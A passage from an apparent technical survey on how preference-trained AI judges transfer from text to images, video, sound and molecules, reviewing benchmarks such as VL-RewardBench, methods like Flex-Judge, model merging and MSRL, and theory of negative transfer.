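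Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, compared eight such concepts. They averaged the differences between vectors for paired sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and added the result while a model generated images. In the model UniAR, these directions from text had on average 84% of the effect of directions from images, despite a clear gap between text and image embeddings. Across three models, emotion transferred most evenly, while left versus right hardly transferred at all. Concepts transferred better when their text and image directions were more similar. A text-trained judge may therefore do better on a picture's mood than on its layout, though steering a generator isn't the same as judging its output.

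Transfer also depends on how fine the distinction is. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise emotions from a model's vectors for one medium (text, audio or images) and tested them on the other two. With five emotions, all six combinations beat the 20% chance rate, but the best reached only about 57%. Transfer was strongest towards text, whereas a text-trained judge has to transfer from text to other media. Telling pleasant from unpleasant emotions worked much better, at 85%. Each emotion had only 25 examples in each medium, so these figures are uncertain.

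### Where in the network do the media meet?

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared language models with vision models layer by layer and found little alignment in the earliest layers and more in the middle and late ones. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, looked for a similar pattern within individual image encoders. They used photographs of objects and pictures of the objects' printed names, such as the word "horse" in various fonts. At each layer, they trained a classifier on one kind of picture and tested it on the other.

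In CLIP, object recognition rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the network and word recognition from about 60%. Transfer between the two increased noticeably only after 90%. Two encoders of similar size trained without captions, DINO and MAE, recognised both objects and words but showed almost no transfer at any layer. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters and four times as many training images showed some transfer. So captions aren't strictly necessary for transfer, but training on them produces it at a much smaller scale. Because the words were also presented as images, the experiment shows which encoders link words to objects, but not how well those encoders align with a separate language model.

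Image vectors may also take several layers to combine with the text after they enter a language model. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied internal vectors from layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model, into layers 15 to 17. Copying the image vectors changed the output very little (a KL divergence of 0.20), while copying the text vectors changed it drastically (34.23). The image vectors had barely changed between those layers, and they affected the text vectors mainly in the last layers. In this model, a score computed from an early layer would reflect little interaction between image and text. Other models may differ. Wang and colleagues found that, across three models, the best layer for reading emotions ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through.

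### Do the vectors contain the quality being judged?

A judge needs vectors that contain what people are judging, as well as a good match between the media. Captions describe what a picture shows and seldom mention noise or a slightly warped hand, so contrastive training does little to make an encoder preserve such details. If an encoder drops the detail that decides 30% of pairs, the judge can only guess on those pairs, and its accuracy can't exceed 85% however good its text training was. Details can also be lost before encoding. Eight frames from a video won't show a jerk that happens between two of them, and a transcript doesn't record whether a voice was clear or distorted.

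Evidence on how much CLIP-style encoders lose is mixed. *Bridging the Perceptual Gap* (2026) cites earlier work showing that CLIP's features tend to miss cues to image quality, and notes that shrinking pictures to the encoder's input size removes more of these cues. Zhang and colleagues list texture and orientation as hard to test through language because they are hard to put into words. But *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that encoders' vectors carry traces of file compression and even of the camera model, and that these traces affect which pictures count as similar.

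The most direct test suggests that models often contain the information needed to judge an image but don't use it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, asked five vision-language models whether photographs were good or poor quality. They also trained linear probes on 2,000 rated photographs to predict human ratings from the models' internal vectors. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on new photographs from the same collection, where 1 is perfect agreement.

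| Source of the quality score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Probe on the middle of the image encoder | 0.90–0.92 |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 0.84–0.91 |
| The model's own answer | 0.54–0.80 |

Most of the loss occurred in the final step, where each model turned its last vector into the word "good" or "poor". All five models gave more weight to colourfulness and less to sharpness than people did. Rewriting one neuron in the last layer to correct this raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.22 in four of the five models.

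But the correction didn't come from text. On the smallest model, Li and colleagues tried a direction based on the difference between descriptions of sharp and blurry pictures, which reached a correlation of 0.57, below the 0.62 of the model's own answer. A probe trained on 100 rated photographs closed 59% of the gap between the model's own answer and the best probe. The probes helped only on similar material, and did no better than the models' own answers on pictures with artificial distortions.

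Some tasks seem to require a better image encoder. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) tested whether models could name the distortion in a picture. One existing model labeled almost every distortion as blur. After fine-tuning, accuracy reached 91%, and training the image encoder helped most. Naming a specific defect probably requires finer information than giving an overall rating.

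Developers could also replace the caption-aligned encoder with an image generator, which has to represent fine detail to produce it. *DiT-Reward* (2026) kept a generator frozen and used image preferences to train a small scoring network on its internal vectors. The network reached pairwise accuracies of 57.5% to 78.0% on four benchmarks. These vectors contain useful information about image preferences, but the experiment didn't test whether a judge could learn to use them from text alone.

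If a text-trained judge does badly on images, a probe trained on about a hundred labelled pictures can help locate the problem. If the probe predicts people's ratings better than the judge does, the vectors contain relevant information that the judge isn't using. If the probe also fails, the encoder may have dropped that information, although the probe may only need more labels or a nonlinear form.

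## How accurate are text-trained judges on images, video and sound?

Text preference training usually makes a judge more accurate on written answers about images, video and sound. In one controlled comparison, judges trained on text did almost as well on answers about video and sound as judges trained on answers about images. The results are weaker when the judge rates a generated picture or video, and one text-trained judge's ratings of synthetic speech were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Many published scores are hard to compare because benchmarks differ in difficulty and researchers test the same judge in different ways.

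### The benchmarks and their leading scores

The most widely used test, VL-RewardBench, contains 1,250 pairs of written answers to questions about images. Of these, 749 test for *hallucination* (describing things that aren't in the picture), 318 test reasoning, and 183 are general requests. Some papers report overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally and so depends mostly on the hallucination pairs. Others report the *macro average*, the plain average of the three category scores.

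*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs with expert labels, covering knowledge, reasoning, safety and other areas. Its second edition includes generated and edited images. GenAI-Bench covers generated images, edited images and generated videos. Omni-RewardBench, by Jin and colleagues, is the broadest. Its 3,725 pairs span nine tasks, including sound and 3D objects, and each pair comes with a written criterion for choosing between the outputs.

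Scores have risen quickly. On VL-RewardBench, the best general model scored 62.5% in late 2024, and a small judge trained on 436,000 preference samples has since reached 82.2% (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *You Only Judge Once*). On Multimodal RewardBench, the best general model scored 72% in early 2025, and Wang and colleagues, who developed MSRL, later measured 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on generated and edited images.

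| Benchmark | Leading score | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (macro average) | 82.2% | Yang and colleagues' judge | April 2026 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 91.1% | Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generated images | 74.4% | Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, edited images | 74.9% | Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 |
| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 75.9% | MSRL, majority of 16 verdicts | March 2026 |
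| GenAI-Bench, edited images | 80.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 |
| GenAI-Bench, generated videos | 82.5% | MSRL, majority of 16 verdicts | March 2026 |
| Omni-RewardBench (ties excluded) | 76.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 |

The 91.1% is an average over four groups of tasks. This averaging raises GPT-4o's score from 71.5% to 74.9%, so the 91.1% slightly overstates the progress since early 2025. General models have also improved since these tests, so the table gives a minimum for what judges could do by late 2026. The text-trained judges below use base models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are more useful for measuring what text training adds than how good judges are now.

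### Flex-Judge: training on 1,000 text examples

In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on about 1,000 text examples and tested it on images, video and sound. The examples came from JudgeLRM-7B, a text judge that writes out its reasoning before it scores one or two chatbot answers. Ko and colleagues picked 1,000 judgments that had long reasoning and scores matching GPT-4o's. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text, images and video. Training took about an hour and a half on two graphics processors.

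The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, in percent. LLaVA-Critic-7B is a judge trained on 113,000 image-text examples.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before text training | 37.7 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 36.3 |
| Flex-Judge | 46.1 | 43.4 | 62.9 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 47.4 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |

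Flex-Judge beat LLaVA-Critic after training on less than a hundredth as many examples, but the two judges started from different models. LLaVA-Critic's base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored only 29.6%, so its image-text training added about 14 points, while Flex-Judge's text training added about 12. The result shows that a small amount of text training can help a lot, but it doesn't show that text training is more effective than image-text training.

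Ko and colleagues also trained a version on 1,000 image-text examples, and it scored 43.8%. They hadn't checked those examples against GPT-4o's scores, though, so the difference could come from the quality of the data.

### Why a useful judge can score below 50%

Flex-Judge's 48.6% on *VL-RewardBench* is below the 50% expected from guessing because of how the benchmark's pairs were chosen. For the general and hallucination categories, *VL-RewardBench* had four small models each judge a large pool of pairs three times. It kept only the pairs that every model got wrong at least twice, then removed those with wrong or ambiguous labels. The remaining 932 pairs make up most of the benchmark's 1,250.

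Suppose a small model misjudges 300 of 1,000 pairs, and a benchmark keeps only those 300. A second judge also misjudges 300 of the original pairs, including 200 that the first model got wrong. It judges 70% of the original pairs correctly but only 33% of the benchmark pairs. Random guessing would score about 50% on both, because its mistakes don't depend on which pairs the first model misjudged.

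Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used for filtering, later scored 19.1% on the hallucination category. Flex-Judge's base model is from the same family and probably makes many of the same mistakes. Flex-Judge scored 62.9% on the reasoning pairs, which the researchers didn't filter in this way. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scored 68.6% overall, close to GPT-4o's 71.5%.

A judge can therefore score 48.6% without guessing, but it still gets many of these difficult cases wrong. GPT-4o scores 67.6% on hallucination, so a better judge could get most of them right.

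Using a larger language model didn't close that gap. A 32-billion-parameter version of Flex-Judge scored 54.5% on general requests, up from 46.1%, but 41.9% on hallucination, down from 43.4%. Ko and colleagues trained the larger version with a method that updates fewer weights, so size wasn't the only difference.

### What happens when the verdict comes first

Ko and colleagues trained another version on the same material that gave its verdict first and its reasoning afterwards. This version scored 39.3% on VL-RewardBench, only 3 points above the base model. Most of Flex-Judge's gain on this benchmark therefore depended on reasoning before the verdict.

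The difference was even larger for safety on MJ-Bench, a test of judges for generated images, where accuracy was 57.5% with reasoning first and 28.4% with the answer first. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a collection of 14 image tasks, the difference was small (53.8% against 52.1%, with ties included). Both versions learned from written explanations, so the experiment tests the effect of the order, not whether the explanations were useful.

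One of Ko and colleagues' examples shows how putting a picture into words can help. Two answers transcribed a Hindi phrase from the picture. In its reasoning, the judge referred to the "unexpected election" mentioned in the phrase, and it marked down the answer that described a financial crisis instead.

### Generated images and video

On GenAI-Bench, Flex-Judge scored higher than its base model in all three tasks. The prompt offered four options (A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad), so random guessing would score 25%.

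| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Flex-Judge | 43.3% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| Flex-Judge, majority of several verdicts | 46.3% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 53.5% | 48.5% |

The improvement depended on the base model. Ko and colleagues gave the same text training to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also accepts sound. It gained 15 points on edited images and 3 on generated images, but lost 1 on generated videos.

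MJ-Bench scores different qualities of an image separately. With ties excluded, Flex-Judge picked the picture without visible defects 89.1% of the time. PickScore and HPS-v2.1, two scoring models trained on human choices between images, did so 89.6% and 93.5% of the time. Flex-Judge was further behind on judging how well a picture matched its prompt, with 59.1% against their 64.6% and 70.1%. Ko and colleagues don't report the base model's scores on this benchmark, so Flex-Judge's ability to spot defects may have come from its earlier training on images rather than from the 1,000 text examples.

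### Sound: content and quality

Ko and colleagues tested the sound version of Flex-Judge on four collections of speech with human ratings. People rated how good the speech sounds in three of them, and how similar two voices are in the fourth, VoxSim. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the human ratings.

| Collection | Base model | Flex-Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best specialised model |
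|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| BVCC | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| SOMOS | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| VoxSim | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

On BVCC, Flex-Judge's scores have a correlation of 0.08 with people's ratings, so they account for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings, while the specialised model's scores account for about 81%. Averaging the scores for each speech synthesiser, which removes some of the noise, raised Flex-Judge's correlation only to 0.14. On NISQA, text training more than doubled the correlation, so it can sometimes help a model judge sound quality.

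Ko and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because audio language models learn mostly from tasks about content, such as answering questions about a recording, and because each collection has its own rating standards. The difference in standards can't explain much if raters in one collection were simply stricter than in another, because that wouldn't change a correlation within a collection.

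The specialised models had a large advantage because they learned from human ratings of speech. Their results still show that audio language models can learn this task. Training on speech ratings raised the correlation of another audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, from −0.07 to 0.68 on BVCC.

Flex-Judge did better on what a recording contains. On JudgeAnything, a benchmark that covers many combinations of media, its accuracy on answers about sound rose from 51.5% to 67.0%, with ties included. Its accuracy on sound generated from a written request barely changed, rising from 39.5% to 40.5%, and on sound generated from other sound it fell from 40.5% to 38.0%. But on sound generated from a picture, it rose from 32.5% to 72.5%. Text training can therefore work for some kinds of generated sound, but a developer can't use a judge's accuracy on one kind to predict its accuracy on another.

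### The molecule study

To test a medium with hardly any preference data, Ko and colleagues used Mol-LLaMA, which combines a language model with encoders for the structure of molecules. They fine-tuned the language model on the same text examples and left the encoders unchanged. The resulting judge scored Mol-LLaMA's answers about whether a molecule passes easily through an artificial membrane.

With the standard prompt, Mol-LLaMA was right 63.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 68.9% when the judge picked the best of 16 answers. Ko and colleagues also used the judge to select 4,253 preference pairs for training Mol-LLaMA, which raised its accuracy to 76.4%.

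Both results are indirect evidence that the judge is accurate. Ko and colleagues don't compare its choices with a simple majority vote over the 16 answers, which might also have improved accuracy. Each training pair also contained one answer generated at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, and one generated at a higher temperature. Ko and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge preferred the low-temperature answer regardless of which answer was shown first, so every pair trained the model to favour its less random answers. This could have helped even if the judge had understood little about molecules.

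A similar attempt with a model for 3D scenes failed because the model could handle only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time and couldn't reason well enough to learn from the examples. The method needs a language model that can already write a coherent argument.

### Merging a text judge with a vision model

In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined Llama-3.2-Vision, which accepts images, with Tulu-2.5-RM, a reward model trained on text preferences. They did no further training. Both models had started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B, so each weight in the shared part of one corresponds to a weight in the other.

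In the method called *task arithmetic*, the developer measures how far each model's weights have moved from the common starting point and adds both changes to it:

merged weight = original + λ × (vision model's change + reward model's change)

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model, 0.56 in the vision model and 0.47 in the reward model. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, and adding them to the original weight with λ = 1 gives a merged weight of 0.53. The best-performing version on VL-RewardBench also used DARE, which deletes some of the changes at random and scales up the rest. The merged judge kept the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's final layer, which produces the score.

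| Judge | Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 42.9% |
| Tulu-2.5-RM, without the image | 38.9% |
| Tulu-2.5-RM, with a written description of the image | 43.8% |
| Merged by simple averaging | 51.0% |
| Merged by task arithmetic with DARE | 59.7% |
| The same merged judge, without the image | 44.5% |

The drop from 59.7% to 44.5% shows that the merged judge used the picture, and that its gain didn't come only from getting better at recognizing what a good answer sounds like. The merged judge also beat the reward model that worked from a description, perhaps because the descriptions left out details that mattered.

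The results were different when Li and colleagues used the judge to pick the best of eight answers. On TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photographs, 58.8% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 48.2% for a random choice and 36.2% when the judge couldn't see the image. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, 30.3% were correct, barely more than the 29.2% for a random choice. The image didn't help there, as the judge scored 32.1% without it.

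Although the method doesn't train on visual preferences, Li and colleagues used 400 image preference pairs to choose λ and the share of changes to keep. The pairs came from RLAIF-V, which is also a source of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. This probably didn't matter much for the VL-RewardBench result, since changing λ had little effect there. The 59.7% is also the highest score among five merging methods, the lowest of which scored 51.0%, so a developer who had to choose a method in advance might expect a somewhat lower score.

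Llama-3.2-Vision chose between two answers in writing, whereas the merged judge scored each answer. Some of the 17-point gain may come from this difference rather than from the text preferences.

### MSRL: from text to captions to images

The MSRL method uses far more data, in the three-stage order described earlier:

1. The judge learns to write out its reasoning from 40,000 text examples. It then practises on 400,000 text preference pairs, earning a reward when its verdict matches the label and another when its output has the right format.
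2. It practises on 20,000 visual preference examples in which captions written by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. The judge then learns to reproduce the caption, and the reasoning based on it, when it is shown the image or video.
3. It practises on 20,000 preference examples with the images and videos themselves.

Wang and colleagues compared this judge with one built on the same model, InternVL3.5-8B, and trained only on the multimodal preference data. The macro average on VL-RewardBench rose from 66.6% to 75.9%. They then left out one part of the training at a time:

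| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual preferences only | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Full MSRL | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Without practice on captions | 73.2% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Without learning to reproduce captions and reasoning | 72.4% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
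| Without the final visual stage | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Removing the text stage lowered accuracy the most, by about 7 points. The drop was largest on general requests (nearly 13 points) and smaller on hallucination (5) and reasoning (4). The text stage includes the examples that teach the judge to write out its reasoning, so the preference labels don't account for the whole 7-point drop.

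Even without the final stage, the judge beat the one trained only on visual preferences by 6 points. But that version wasn't trained purely on text either. The labels in its second stage came from people's or models' choices between visual items or answers about them, and the judge also trained on the images and videos when it learned to reproduce the captions. Wang and colleagues' ablations don't include a judge that stopped after the first stage, so they show that adding text preferences to visual ones helps, but not how accurate this judge would have been with text alone.

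MSRL also did better than visual training alone on generated images (75.7% against 70.2% on GenAI-Bench) and generated videos (81.4% against 68.3%). Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing individual stages only on VL-RewardBench, so the source of these gains is unclear. The text stage, the GPT-5 captions or both may have helped.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The table puts the three methods on the same measure, the macro average on VL-RewardBench.

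| Method | Comparison model | With text preferences | Visual preference data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge | 39.7% | 50.8% | None |
| Model merging | 42.8% | 57.3% | 400 pairs, to choose settings |
| MSRL | 66.6% | 75.9% | 20,000 captioned and 20,000 visual examples |

The gains are similar, between 9 and 15 points, but they are measured from different baselines. The first two methods start from models with no preference training for judging images, whereas MSRL is compared with a model that already had it. The final scores can't be used to rank the methods either, because each method used a different base model.

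The scores before text training are also uncertain. Ko and colleagues measured a macro average of 39.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Flex-Judge's base model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, report 36.9% for it, but Yang and colleagues measured 66.7%. If 66.7% is right, the base model with a suitable prompt is far better than Flex-Judge. In that case, text training may have mostly taught the model to give its verdict in a usable form.

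One of Ko and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On MLLM-as-a-Judge with ties excluded, the base model scored 42.5% and Flex-Judge 65.5%. A model that understood the task and merely guessed would get about half right, so the base model was probably calling ties or failing to give a clear verdict on many pairs. The order experiment is evidence against the explanation, because the version that answered first had the same chance to learn the format and still gained little on VL-RewardBench. Testing both models with several prompts would help settle the question.

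GenAI-Bench scores also come from tests with different numbers of options. On generated images, GPT-4o scored 45.6% with four options, while Wang and colleagues, whose judges choose only between A and B, report 59.6% for it. Flex-Judge's 43.3% therefore can't be compared with MSRL's 75.7%.

The choice of average can change how judges rank. In Chen and colleagues' results, the judge Skywork-VL-Reward scores higher than UnifiedReward-Think on overall accuracy (73.0% to 71.5%) but lower on the macro average (68.8% to 71.8%). The benchmark's maintainers also modified it four days after Ko and colleagues finished their experiments.

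A judge can also score high because its test data resembles its training data. Jin and colleagues trained their main judge on 83,124 pairs from RLAIF-V, among other data. It scored 94.2% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination category, which draws partly on the same dataset, and 60.4% on reasoning. Familiar kinds of questions and answers would have made the hallucination pairs easier, though the scores don't prove that the judge had seen those pairs in training.

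### Which judgments carry over?

Jin and colleagues also tested what a judge can learn from text alone. They trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 separately on three kinds of preference data: written answers to text questions, written answers about images, and generated images and videos. The table shows each judge's percentage accuracy on Omni-RewardBench, with ties included.

| Task | Trained on text | Trained on answers about images | Trained on generated images and videos | Trained on everything |
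|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to text questions | 74.3 | 74.5 | 52.3 | 75.3 |
| Answers about images | 54.7 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 60.2 |
| Answers about videos | 66.4 | 66.8 | 51.5 | 68.9 |
| Answers about sound | 69.8 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| Generated images | 45.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Generated videos | 43.9 | 48.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Generated sound | 56.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| Generated 3D objects | 49.7 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
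| Edited images | 54.2 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 59.0 |

For answers about videos and sound, the text-trained judge was within half a point of the judge trained on answers about images, and within 3 points of the one trained on everything. It was about 5 points behind on answers about images. For generated images, videos and 3D objects, it was 14 to 21 points behind the judge trained on generated images and videos.

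The judge trained on answers about images did even worse on generated images than the text-trained judge, so having images in the training data wasn't enough to close that gap. It mattered more whether the judge had learned to compare written answers or visual outputs. This fits the earlier distinction between a change of task and a change of medium. A question about a video changes the medium, but the judge still compares written answers. Comparing two generated videos changes the task as well.

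The trained judges can be compared more fairly with each other than with the original model. For each trained judge, Jin and colleagues chose the score difference that counts as a tie to maximize accuracy on the benchmark. The original model gave written verdicts and didn't have that advantage. Even so, it scored 47.4% on generated images, 2 points more than the text-trained judge. The text-trained judge's 45.4% is probably close to guessing, since a judge that guesses and never calls a tie gets half of the untied pairs right.

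The other studies mostly fit this pattern. Text training helped Flex-Judge most with reasoning about images and MSRL most with general requests. Both MSRL and the larger Flex-Judge improved less at checking an answer against the picture. The merged judge improved a great deal at this, with a hallucination score of 61.7%, compared with 38.4% for the vision model and 31.4% for the reward model. Merging a vision model with a reward model can evidently improve perception, at least on pairs of written answers.

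The evidence is mixed on how well text-trained judges assess whether an output matches its prompt. Flex-Judge improved on GenAI-Bench, which combines prompt matching with visual quality, but on MJ-Bench it was worse at judging prompt matching than models trained on image preferences. The evidence is weakest for judging perceptual quality. Flex-Judge's good score on visible defects has no baseline for comparison, and its speech ratings improved little except on NISQA. One likely reason is that it learned from its text examples to look for correctness, completeness and relevance, none of which describes how natural a voice sounds.

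## When does text training make a judge worse?

Training on text can weaken a judge's use of images, teach it preferences that conflict with what people want from answers about images, or make it rely on patterns in the wording. The last problem also affects judges trained on images. In most published comparisons, text training helped overall, and the harm appeared on particular tasks or when developers used too much text or mixed it in carelessly. Determining whether text training helped or harmed a judge takes from a few dozen to several thousand labelled image pairs, depending on the size of the effect.

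### The comparison that defines negative transfer

*Negative transfer* occurs when training on a source task makes a model worse at the target task. Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) warned in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* that this can happen when the two tasks are too dissimilar. They asked how to detect it with very little data from the target task.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave a formal definition. Let A be a training method, S the source data, T the target data and R the resulting model's error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when:

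R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

Both sides use the same method, A, with the source data on the left and without it on the right. The difference between them is the *negative transfer gap*. Comparing A with the best possible target-only method would wrongly attribute A's weaknesses to the source data, and a poor method would count as negative transfer even if it ignored that data. If we instead picked the best method for each side, negative transfer could never occur, because the best method with source data can always ignore that data.

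A judge can appear better or worse than its base model depending on which score for the base model is used. On VL-RewardBench, Flex-Judge scored 11 points higher than its base model when Flex-Judge's developers tested both, but 16 points lower than another team's score for that base model. Only the first comparison uses the same testing method for both models, but the second matters to a developer who just wants the better judge.

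Negative transfer also depends on how much labelled target data the developer has. Wang and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network to recognise 31 kinds of office objects, using photographs from Amazon as the source and digital SLR photographs as the target. They damaged part of the source data by distorting images and replacing labels at random. The table gives the negative transfer gap in percentage points of accuracy. A positive number means the source data lowered accuracy.

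| Target training images with labels | Source intact | 30% damaged | 70% damaged | 90% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

Without target labels, the network could only guess if it didn't use the source, so even badly damaged source data helped. Once half the target images had labels, using the source did harm even when its data was intact. Unlike this network, a text-trained judge starts from a multimodal model that can already judge images to some extent, so text training can make it worse even if the developer has no image labels.

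Wang and colleagues also tried to filter out harmful source examples. They trained a second network to tell source examples from target examples, using both the image and its label, and gave more weight to source examples that resembled the target. The filter needed target labels to find the harmful examples. Averaged over the four levels of damage, it raised accuracy by 0.1 points with no target labels, 9.4 points with 10% labelled and 16.7 points with half labelled.

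### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Some common divergences, including the HΔH-divergence, are symmetric, so they give text and images the same distance in either direction. Others, such as the KL divergence, do depend on direction but ignore which judges training could produce. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, proposed a measure that depends on both the direction and the class of judges. Let E_S(h) and E_T(h) be a judge's *excess error* on source and target, meaning its error minus the lowest error that any judge in the class reaches there. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest ρ for which some modest constant C satisfies, for every judge h:

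E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C × E_S(h)

When C = 1, a judge with 1% excess error on text has at most 1% excess error on images if ρ = 1, 10% if ρ = 2, and 32% if ρ = 4.

An example adapted from theirs shows how the direction of transfer can matter. Suppose a judge has to learn the point on a scale at which an answer's mistakes become unacceptable. Answers about images are spread evenly along the scale, but text answers get rarer close to the correct cut-off because most are clearly good or clearly bad. If the judge's cut-off is 0.1 too high, it misjudges 10% of the image items but only 1% of the text items (0.1²), so ρ is 2. If the judge is trained on images until it misjudges 1% of them, its cut-off is off by only 0.01 and it misjudges 0.01% of text items. Training on images would therefore work well for text, but a judge trained on text would still be unreliable on borderline images.

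The exponent ρ also determines how much the source data is worth. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) treats n source examples as equivalent to n^(1/ρ) target examples. Ignoring constants and differences in label noise, 26 million text pairs would be worth 26 million image pairs if ρ is 1, about 5,100 if ρ is 2, and about 300 if ρ is 3. If ρ is below 1, source examples are worth more than the same number of target examples, for instance because their labels are cleaner. Hanneke and Kpotufe didn't measure ρ on real data, so these figures don't show how much text is worth for a real judge.

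The exponent ρ can be favourable when other measures are not. In another of their examples, source items are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target items between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off is 1/2. Here ρ is 1, so training on the source works about as fast as training on the target, even though a standard divergence of 1/4 suggests that some error will remain however much source data there is. The source and target don't even have to overlap. But the main analysis assumes that the best judge for the source is also a best judge for the target. If people's preferences change with the medium, ρ can be infinite, and no amount of text removes the resulting error.

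*BaseReward* (2025) reports one-way transfer in real judges. Text preferences helped a multimodal judge, but adding multimodal preferences to the text data did not improve its results on two text-only benchmarks. The paper suggests choosing between a text judge and a multimodal judge according to the input. The distributions may not be the cause, though, because the judge already had plenty of text labels, which left less for any other source to add on text benchmarks.

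Hanneke and Kpotufe also proved that, up to a constant factor, a developer can reach the best possible error by using only the more informative of the two datasets. The developer usually doesn't know which one that is, but the following procedure does nearly as well without that knowledge:

1. Train a judge on the image labels alone.
2. Keep every judge in the class whose error on those labels is not clearly higher.
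3. From these, pick the one with the lowest error on text.

The second step limits the damage if the text preferences are misleading, and the third step uses them if they are useful. Nobody can search every possible setting of a large neural network, so in practice the procedure can guide the design of training methods but can't be followed exactly.

### Forgetting how to use images

A multimodal judge processes text and images with the same language model, so training on text also changes how the judge handles images. When Ko and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on more text examples, its scores rose on two text benchmarks, JudgeLM and PandaLM, but fell on two multimodal ones, MLLM-as-a-Judge and MJ-Bench. They attribute the decline to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. In their account, the language model became less able to represent visual and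 audio features.

This is one reason Flex-Judge stopped at about 1,000 examples. It also used examples that the model could already predict well. JudgeLRM-7B, the judge that wrote them, is built on the same language model as Flex-Judge, and sampling its answers at a low temperature gave text with a lower initial loss. A lower loss generally means smaller changes to the weights, which disrupt the model's other abilities less. Low-temperature examples did work better in Flex-Judge's tests, but those tests measured the judge's scores rather than its visual features, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

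Training on image tasks can also make a judge forget some of its text training. Wang and colleagues, who developed MSRL, found that using only captioned examples in the caption stage clearly lowered accuracy, because the judge lost some of the reasoning it had learned from text. Mixing ordinary text preferences back in prevented this. Accuracy was highest, at 75.5%, with four captioned examples for every text example. Equal shares made too little use of the captions, and a ratio of five to one brought no further gain.

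The two results are compatible because the judges were trained under different conditions. Ko and colleagues added text to the training of a judge that had no image preferences to learn from, whereas the MSRL judge's training included a small share of text to maintain an existing skill. Neither result gives a ratio that developers can apply elsewhere, since the best amount of text probably depends on the base model and how much training has already changed it.

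### Choosing text preferences that don't conflict

Even if a judge forgets nothing, it can learn the wrong preferences from text. People may favour long, detailed answers to general questions, but each extra detail in an answer about a photograph could describe something that isn't there. To address this in RoVRM, Wang and colleagues selected the text examples that best fit the later training on images.

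The method compares examples by their gradients. An example's gradient determines how training on it would change the judge's parameters. Suppose a judge has one parameter for length and one for accuracy. Training on a text pair in which people chose the longer answer changes these parameters by (1, 0.5), and training on an image pair in which they chose a shorter, more accurate answer changes them by (−1, 0.5). The dot product of these changes is −1 + 0.25 = −0.75. Because it is negative, a small training step on the text pair increases the judge's loss on the image pair.

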